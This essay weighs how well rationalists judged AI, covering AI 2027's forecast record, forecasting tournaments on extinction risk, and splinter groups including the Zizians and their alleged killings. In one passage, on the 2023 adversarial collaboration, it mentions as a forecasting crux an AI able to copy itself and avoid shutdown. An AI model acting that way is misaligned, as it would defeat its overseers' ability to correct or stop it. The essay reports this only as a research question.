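|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents appear but struggle to become popular | Correct |
| Mid-2025 | AI scores 85% on a test of fixing software bugs | 74.5% |
| June 2025 | A leading company is worth $500 billion | True by October 2025 |
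| Late 2025 | Revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Late 2025 | Rivals are three to nine months behind the leader | Two months at most |
| Early 2026 | AI coding speeds up AI research by half | Coding was increasingly automatic, but research gained less speed |
| Mid-2026 | China merges its companies' AI research | No sign of this |
| Mid-2026 | The best Chinese AI is six months behind | About four months on one measure |
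| September 2026 | Revenue of $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have graded their own predictions twice. In February, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At 75% of the scenario's pace, the progress it described for the 15 months after its publication would take 20 months, so the world would reach the scenario's July 2026 stage in December 2026.

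They chose which predictions to count, which affects the result. The August grading dropped some older predictions, including the one about fixing software bugs, one of the clearest misses. Todd also ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but he takes the figure of 70% to 90% from its authors. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, provides a more independent opinion. Its forecasters had studied the story's models before publication and thought the predictions were too fast. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the details seemed "scarily close to our reality".

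The largest errors included both overestimates and underestimates. The authors call public attention their biggest mistake, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase in how much people cared about AI. Their model also implied that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about three working weeks. In May, the longest measured task length was 3 hours and 6 minutes, and in October Todd still expected about six hours by the end of the year, a twentieth of the forecast. But the story's account of 2026 is mostly about coding and doesn't include AI solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

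The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mainly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. Their success so far shows that the trends continued and that the forecasters were willing to believe they would. Nardo thinks this willingness was much of good AI forecasters' advantage, since the graphs pointed to things that sounded like science fiction. An advocate of training could claim this as a skill that LessWrong teaches, but people can learn to extend a line on a graph without the Sequences, and many who had read a great deal about AI risk still expected too little progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that one of its author's January predictions for the year was clearly too cautious by early March.

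The events that would make AI dangerous come later in the *AI 2027* scenario, so nobody can check those predictions yet. *AI 2027* also never said that superhuman AI would probably arrive in 2027. That was the most likely single year in its forecasts, but the median estimates were somewhat later. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their estimates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

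### The problem of selection

Yudkowsky's early warning is weak evidence for rationality training because he came to fear AI before he wrote the essays he used to teach reasoning. He might have used the skills he later taught, but he might also have been lucky or unusually interested in the subject.

Someone who went to LessWrong to learn Bayes's rule would soon also read there that AI might kill everyone. If that person later worried about AI, the cause could be better reasoning, but it could also be the essays about AI or friends who already believed them.

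People who worry about AI are also more likely to join rationalist groups. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programmers already worry about AI. If half of them join a group and only 5% of the other 900 do, 50 of the group's 95 members will be worried. That is more than half, compared with a tenth of all programmers, even though the group has not taught anyone anything or changed anyone's mind.

A similar selection effect influences which forecasts become famous. In 2021 many people were guessing what AI would do, and Kokotajlo's guesses became famous because so many of them came true. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it attracted attention at once, before anyone could know which of its predictions would succeed.

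An experimenter could separate these causes by teaching people to reason, without mentioning AI, and then asking them much later how dangerous they think AI is. But a change of opinion would not show which opinion was right. For now, the best comparison is between rationalists and people whom researchers chose for their accurate forecasts of other events.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose work builds on the IARPA tournament, made this comparison in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people took part from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers. The rest were superforecasters from the IARPA tournament or, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, from a public forecasting site where they had done very well.

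Participants first made their own forecasts, then explained their reasons and revised their answers in teams. The institute paid them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar reported the median answers about AI.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
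| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

The experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that combining expert knowledge with forecasting skill should have led the two groups to agree, but did not. One participant blamed the format, in which people mostly argued in written comments and could not easily call one another to explore a disagreement.

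Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, considered a less flattering explanation. People who simply followed the evidence should have moved towards one another, but participants may instead have looked for support for what they already believed, especially on questions about 2100, which will not be settled in time to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was, a common mistake among people who mostly talk to those who agree with them.

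The experts were also not independent of the movement. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only about 30 experts answered the questions about AI. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that half of all the experts dropped out, and suspected that anyone willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world with people they didn't know was more open than most to strange ideas. So it would be wrong to treat the 3% as the opinion of AI experts in general, or as independent support for the rationalists.

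There are also reasons to doubt the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave even lower estimates of the danger. But the superforecasters were better at this only when predicting one another, and many of them had discussed forecasts together at length. How researchers ask such questions can also change the answers. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages.

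### Two months of argument

The institute then tried a smaller and more intense discussion. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. All the worried participants were experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

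They were looking for cruxes. A good crux was a question that would be answered by 2030 and whose answer would greatly change people's estimates of the chance that AI would destroy or permanently cripple civilisation by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, reports that the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried people who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, so the discussion doesn't explain the whole fall.

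Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement. Both sides also thought AI would probably outdo people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But the worried group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

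Much of the disagreement was about which starting point to use. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents when humans came. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see a real AI system do something dangerous. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

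Another strong crux was whether people's peers would change their minds. Following peers can be sensible, because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared. But if everyone waits for everyone else, a group can hold on to a mistake for a long time.

These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes better discussion will produce agreement about AI. The participants had time, money and good intentions, and they used a method close to CFAR's double crux, although CFAR had not trained them in it. They came to understand one another but still disagreed. The study was too small to show that nobody could do better, and several participants had strong reasons to defend a view that was already part of their work.

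### What forecasters got wrong about progress

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes AI as the main surprise. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests and in an international mathematics competition for school students.

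| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four surprises happened because AI improved faster than people expected, so it is safer to treat them as closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Counted that way, they are about 2.5 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters', compared with about 65 times if they were independent. That is a good reason to trust the experts more about AI progress, but far from a decisive one.

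Across all the subjects in the tournament, including climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. That result fits the success of *AI 2027*, which relied on the same rule for its first two years.

The institute also found no clear connection between how well people forecast the next three years and whether they thought AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100.

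The Forecasting Research Institute's latest major update on timelines, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), defined artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 by about twice as much as the experts had. Both groups may still have underestimated the pace of progress. They expected AI to reach tasks of about three and a half hours, with 80% success, by the end of the year, but it had reached three hours and six minutes before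 the survey closed.

### What the disagreement implies about risk

The people with the best record of forecasting world events have therefore been worse at forecasting AI than experts, and much less worried about it. One might conclude that they are wrong about the danger too. Some of their optimism did come from expecting slow progress. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (These medians cover only the people who answered a later survey, so they differ slightly from the tournament's.)

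Correcting the superforecasters' timelines in this way more than quadruples their estimate, but the experts' estimate is still six times higher. Most of the gap must come from other beliefs, such as how likely an advanced AI is to turn against people and whether it could kill everyone. Faster progress on mathematics and coding is weak evidence about either. Rationalists who were right about the speed of AI progress therefore deserve more trust on that subject, but only a little more on extinction.

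Even the low estimates are high enough to warrant attention to AI. A 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. When the institute asked how people would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the 2023 discussions called a 1% risk high. People whose estimates differ by a factor of ten or more can still agree that AI safety deserves more money, although they may disagree about drastic steps such as an international halt.

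The superforecasters' record is awkward for rationality training. Researchers have tested their general judgement more thoroughly than anyone else's, but on AI it did not make up for knowing less about the subject. This supports the sceptic who told CFAR that knowledge of AI matters more than general thinking skill. But the 2024 survey of AI researchers shows that knowledge is not enough either. Judging AI well may take both, as with Lifland, who had a forecasting record and years of work on AI. A reader of the tournament's results pointed out that Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that many of its members belonged to the same community.

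### What the movement did with its judgement

The clearest result of the rationalist movement's early worry about AI is a field of research. MIRI and the Alignment Forum gave people a place to study the danger before universities offered one. METR began inside a research centre that Christiano founded, and its measurements of how long a task AI can complete are now a standard way to track progress. Forecasters who think the danger is small use them too. Nobody has measured how much this research has reduced the danger.

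Rationalists have also warned governments. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. In July 2026 its authors' group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. This is more political attention than the movement had in its first 20 years, but attention does not necessarily lead to policy, and the *AI 2027* authors' own survey measure found no growth in public concern.

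The movement also recruited people, some through CFAR, and many of its recruits now work on AI safety. Some work for the companies building AI. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before becoming one of the industry's best-known critics.

Some of the movement's help to those companies was more direct. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get started by providing an introduction to Peter Thiel. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a good position to know why OpenAI began, though he was also crediting Yudkowsky, a critic, with something Yudkowsky would hate to have done. A member of the team behind *AI 2027* worked at an investment fund that, according to Astral Codex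 Ten, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Other investors might have funded all three companies, and faster chips would have made large neural networks possible anyway. People who believe this may be glad that some of those in charge had at least read the warnings. But if Yudkowsky is right that superintelligence would kill everyone, his help to DeepMind was one of the movement's worst mistakes.

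Both effects came from the judgement that AI would become extremely powerful. An early investor in Anthropic profited from being right about that, and would have made just as much money without believing AI was dangerous.

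## Splinter groups and whether the training can do harm

Diminishing returns would only make further training a waste of time, but more training can also leave a person worse off. A small example may be the man Anna Salamon calls Bob, who burnt out a second time after she had talked him out of his worries. Critics usually point to much more serious harm in a few small groups on the edge of the movement. These became high-demand groups, which ask for extreme commitment and control over members' lives, and police and prosecutors have linked one of them to six deaths.

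### The Zizians and the six deaths

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for the people around Jack LaSota, who calls herself Ziz. According to *How Best to Explain Zizian-linked Violence?*, she came to the Bay Area by the mid-2010s, joined the rationalists out of concern about AI, and later broke with them. The people around her are mostly young computer scientists who seem to share her radical views on veganism, animal rights, gender and AI. LaSota rejects the name, and her lawyers say she denies that she and her friends formed a cult (Newsday, 2026).

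The table follows the count in WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), with later charges added.

| Date and place | Who died | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | Emma Borhanian, a member | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham face murder charges |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko, a member's parents | Their daughter Michelle faces murder charges |
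| January 2025, California | Curtis Lind, the group's former landlord | Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge |
| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a border agent | Teresa Youngblut faces a murder charge |
| January 2025, Vermont | Felix Bauckholt, a member | No reported murder charge |

Lind shot and killed Borhanian. Prosecutors say she was one of several tenants who attacked him when he tried to evict them for unpaid rent, and that he shot her after one of them ran a sword through him. Officials decided that Lind had acted in self-defence and charged two of the alleged attackers with murder over her death, according to WHYY's *A Vermont border agent's death was the latest violence*. Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty. Lind was due to testify in that case but was stabbed to death first. Prosecutors allege that Snyder lay in wait for him to stop him from testifying, according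 to Open Vallejo (2025).

A border agent shot Bauckholt. Investigators say Youngblut had just fired on Maland without warning during a traffic stop and Bauckholt was reaching for a gun. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have said they will seek the death penalty. In July 2026 the defence complained that it had received little of the government's evidence after 18 months (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026).

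The newest case concerns the deaths of Michelle Zajko's parents. Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, quotes the Pennsylvania prosecutor as saying "We don't have a smoking gun". WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* (2026) reports that the evidence includes shell casings from Zajko's garden in Vermont that match those at the scene. The prosecutor believes Zajko had accomplices but does not know who they were. In a 2025 letter to the media, Zajko denied killing her parents.

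The death toll depends on which deaths are counted. The usual figure of six covers four people outside the group and two members, one shot by Lind and the other by a border agent. NCITE's *The Zizians Explained* (2025), a briefing from an American counterterrorism research centre, refers to six murders, although the reported murder charges cover only five of the deaths. SFist (2025) adds the suicides of two people linked to the group, which would bring the total to eight.

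Reports from February to November 2026 describe all of these defendants as awaiting trial. LaSota faces gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland and a charge of obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths, but no reported charge of killing anyone. In March 2026 her lawyer told a federal judge that she might not be mentally fit for trial, and the judge ordered an evaluation over LaSota's objections. In November, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported that she would act as her own lawyer in the federal gun case.

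### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Two other groups did less violent harm. Most of the detail comes from *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article by Ozy Brennan published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with various groups on the edge of the movement. Brennan is a rationalist and knew some of them socially, which won their trust but made the study less independent. Its account of both groups rests on interviews rather than court findings.

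Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology, called Connection Theory. Its researchers drew diagrams of one another's beliefs and goals. They also practised "belief reporting", in which a person resolves to tell the truth and says what they really believe. Someone who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them, take the report as a discovery, and end the relationship.

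Leverage's researchers later came to think that mental processes could pass from person to person through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor, but many of them gradually began to believe in the occult. Even deciding whose turn it was to get groceries meant working around someone's beliefs about magic. The group eventually split into factions that fought one another with rituals. Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be losing sleep to panic attacks from sessions she had undergone herself.

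Black Lotus, by contrast, had a dominant leader. It was a camp at Burning Man, an annual arts festival in the Nevada desert, and took much of its philosophy from a roleplaying game. Brennan describes its leader, Brent Dill, as an alleged rapist, and reports accounts of sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs. One interviewee thought Dill's teaching had done more harm than either the violations or the pressure. Dill taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others, and the interviewee took a long time to trust anyone again.

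When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill asked several others what they thought and sent one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. This works even if few people agree. If each of four followers independently has a 25% chance of siding with Dill, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. The objector would usually meet someone who sincerely supported Dill, and would never hear from those who did not.

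### The explanations Brennan collected

Several interviewees thought the Sequences contained ideas that a cult could form around. Brennan sees in the essays an implicit promise that anyone who learns the art of thinking can solve their own problems and join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. Newcomers instead find ordinary people whose best techniques are in a statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Some newcomers keep looking for the authority they had hoped to find. Brennan doesn't think Yudkowsky wants that role, since he keeps his distance from community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

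The promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, traumatised, out of work or struggling to pay Bay Area rents. Many were transgender people, who often lose their families' support. Such people are easier to mistreat and find it harder to leave because they have nowhere else to go.

Academics who study abusive groups often treat a group's beliefs as an excuse for control that comes from threats, isolation or lack of sleep. But most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs did the damage in their groups. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing one's goals even if that requires breaking rules. Someone with both habits and a false theory can do a lot more harm than someone who only holds the theory.

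Brennan gives the Zizians as the clearest case and attributes their violence to an unusual decision theory, on which a person should always escalate when threatened. One argument for this rule is that nobody will bother to threaten someone who is certain to fight back. But the rule can only deter people who know about it, and a landlord may not. If fighting is 100 times as harmful to a person as giving in, the rule leaves them better off only if it deters more than 99% of the threats they would otherwise face.

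Brennan concedes that any account of the Zizians is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview. The prosecutors' allegations also suggest more ordinary motives. Someone might attack a landlord to avoid eviction, or kill a witness to keep him from testifying, without following any decision theory. But Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so if he did kill Lind, her ideas explain it better than pressure from people living around him.

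The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew members of both Leverage and the Zizians, described how distrust of experts can lead to obedience. Rationalists learn that society is wrong about important things, so they try to work things out for themselves. Some are not good enough at it, and others realise that they aren't and look for somebody wiser. Taylor said, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical ..." These people give up both their own judgement and the usual ways of catching an expert's mistakes.

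Fear of AI makes all this worse. To someone who expects humanity to die out soon, nursing or writing novels can seem pointless, but many people lack the skills for AI research or policy. Some attach themselves to any project that claims to help, or spend years trying to fix whatever keeps them from being useful. People can use the same reasoning to justify almost any sacrifice. Dill persuaded some people that he would achieve extraordinary things once he was no longer depressed, and that curing him was therefore worth any amount of their time or money.

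### Why groups with outside tasks did better

When Brennan asked people to describe an ordinary day, members of the harmful groups remembered endless talk about psychology and each other. One recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed that someone intended to let down their comrades. People from Benton House, the first rationalist group house, remembered learning to drive, getting a programming job and playing calibration games.

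Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, and he believed the future of the universe depended on him getting out of bed to learn programming. He became a programmer and now donates to AI safety and global health. So a vulnerable person with a grand sense of mission can do well in a close group. Within Leverage, the team that worked on a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, while the teams that held long Connection Theory sessions did not.

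People working on an outside task find out when they are wrong. No leader can explain away a program that doesn't run, but people can hold on to a theory about a housemate's hidden motives whatever the evidence, because they can take a denial as a sign that the motives are well hidden. Tasks also take up time, bring people into contact with outsiders, and teach skills that make it easier to leave. One member of Black Lotus had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He ran a team of a dozen people and found that he was good at it.

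In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, Salamon wrote that people at Burning Man experiment with their identities, sex and drugs, but also have to repair electronic sculptures in a desert without spare parts, which keeps testing their new habits of mind against the physical world. She thought CFAR's workshops had too little of this kind of testing and asked readers for suggestions.

CFAR worked on psychology but never became like Leverage. Brennan thinks this is because it tested most new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that did not seem to leave workshop participants happier and better off. Salamon now considers such feedback too weak to show whether a technique helped anyone solve hard problems, but it may still have kept the staff in touch with ordinary life.

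Outside tasks may help less than they seem to, because healthier people find it easier to hold a job or run a project. Leverage also moved people between teams when they fitted in badly, so the worst teams may have ended up with the people who were already struggling. Technical skill alone is no protection, since several of the Zizians were talented programmers.

### Three readings of the same cases

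These cases allow at least three interpretations. The movement's ideas may cause harm. The movement may attract people who were already at risk and would have come to harm elsewhere. Or any close subculture of its size may produce a few such groups, and people notice the rationalist ones because the stories are stranger. Rape, abuse and murder happen in many communities, but journalists seldom have the culprits' decision theory to explain as well. One of Brennan's interviewees took this third view, suggesting that rationalists are "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other people but no more dysfunctional.

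The groups' beliefs are the best evidence that ideas matter. Nobody at Leverage would have feared sabotage by demons without a theory that minds can infect one another. But ideas can influence the form a breakdown takes without making breakdowns more common. A person who becomes paranoid might fear the devil in a religious community or a hostile AI among rationalists.

To distinguish the three readings, researchers could enroll people as they first joined several subcultures, such as rationalist meetups, meditation communities and political groups. They would record each person's mental health, money, housing and family support at the start, then follow everyone for years. Assessors who did not know a group's beliefs would judge whether it had become abusive. If newcomers to rationalism fared worse than similar newcomers to equally close groups, that would suggest the ideas were doing harm.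 If they fared worse only because more of them were already unwell or isolated, recruitment would be the better explanation. If abusive groups were about equally common in all the subcultures, rationalists would have no special problem.

Such a study would have to be very large. If one newcomer in a thousand ended up in an abusive group each year, researchers would need to follow roughly 5,000 people in each of two subcultures for five years to reliably detect twice that rate in one of them.

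Brennan's count of "perhaps half a dozen" groups can't establish whether rationalists produce such groups unusually often. Even if everyone agreed on which groups to count, six cases would be compatible with an underlying average from about two to 13. If another subculture of the same size had produced only two, chance alone would give a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. Nobody has made such a count for a comparable subculture, and nobody knows exactly how many rationalists there are. The evidence on violence is even more limited, since all six deaths involve a single group.

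The harm most plausibly comes from a combination of isolation, having nowhere else to go, and spending every day on a theory that nothing outside the group can correct. If so, the way some people live while they learn is more dangerous than learning about probability. The four-year forecasting tournament's 45-minute lessons didn't require anyone to move house, give up old friends or discuss their childhood late into the night. A retreat of several days is riskier, and a group whose members depend on it for work, housing and therapy is the riskiest.

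### Psychiatric risk at workshops

Salamon advised people with a history of mania, hypomania (a milder form of mania) or psychosis not to come to CFAR's new workshops. Her reason was that there was some evidence that such workshops, like meditation retreats and even philosophy books, may trigger mania or psychosis in people prone to them. She told anyone at risk who was still tempted to come to ask their psychiatrist first, and she asked everyone to leave cannabis and other recreational drugs at home, or at least not to share them.

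The warning is sensible, but it protects only those who know they are at risk. Psychosis often first appears in a person's twenties, and the average participant in CFAR's main survey was 27. At that age, some participants would fall ill soon after a workshop even if it had no effect on them. CFAR could check for an effect by asking former participants when any episodes occurred and comparing the month after the workshop with other months in the same people's lives. More episodes in that month would suggest that the workshop, or the lost sleep and excitement that came with it, had contributed.

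Salamon also worries about harms that fall short of a psychiatric diagnosis. People who have never tampered with their own minds often have what she calls "mental grip strength", which includes the ability to keep noticing that something is awful. Someone who has learned to reframe every bad feeling may lose that ability, and would then be slower to leave a bad job or group. In the discussion of her announcement, another person said that CFAR's earlier activities had helped many people but had also fairly often damaged people's thinking, partly because newcomers had too little say in how the group described itself.

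### When a little training is worse than none

Taylor's remark about people who are not good enough at thinking for themselves suggests how the training could do harm at first and good later. Imagine 1,000 customs and pieces of received advice, of which 950 are sound and 50 are mistaken. Someone who follows them all makes 50 errors. A beginner who has learned to question convention catches 30 of the 50 mistakes, but also wrongly rejects 10% of the sound advice, or 95 items. With the 20 mistakes not caught, that makes 115 errors. If further practice cuts the share of sound advice rejected to 2%, or 19 items, the total falls to 39. For someone who catches 30 mistakes, independent thinking reduces errors only if they reject less than about 3% of the sound advice.

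No study has measured these rates. In the experiments on games, videos and forecasting, a short lesson improved people's performance on average, which is evidence against harm from that kind of teaching. But the researchers chose the questions, and participants did not make major changes to their lives based on the answers. Outside the laboratory, habitually departing from convention has had both good and bad results. Brennan credits rationalists with sound early judgements about COVID-19, when others were still saying that masks didn't work.

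Some of these errors also do more harm than others. A person who wrongly rejects common advice about diet may lose a few months of good health, while one who wrongly rejects the rule against violence may kill someone. Brennan therefore suggests that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions", which are things a person should not do even with a really good argument for doing them. Brennan also advises people to trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, particularly if it concludes that hurting someone is acceptable or that nothing else matters. The case for AI risk can be long and abstract, and some people conclude from it that nothing else matters. Someone who follows Brennan's advice can still work on AI safety, but should keep some friends who think the danger is small.
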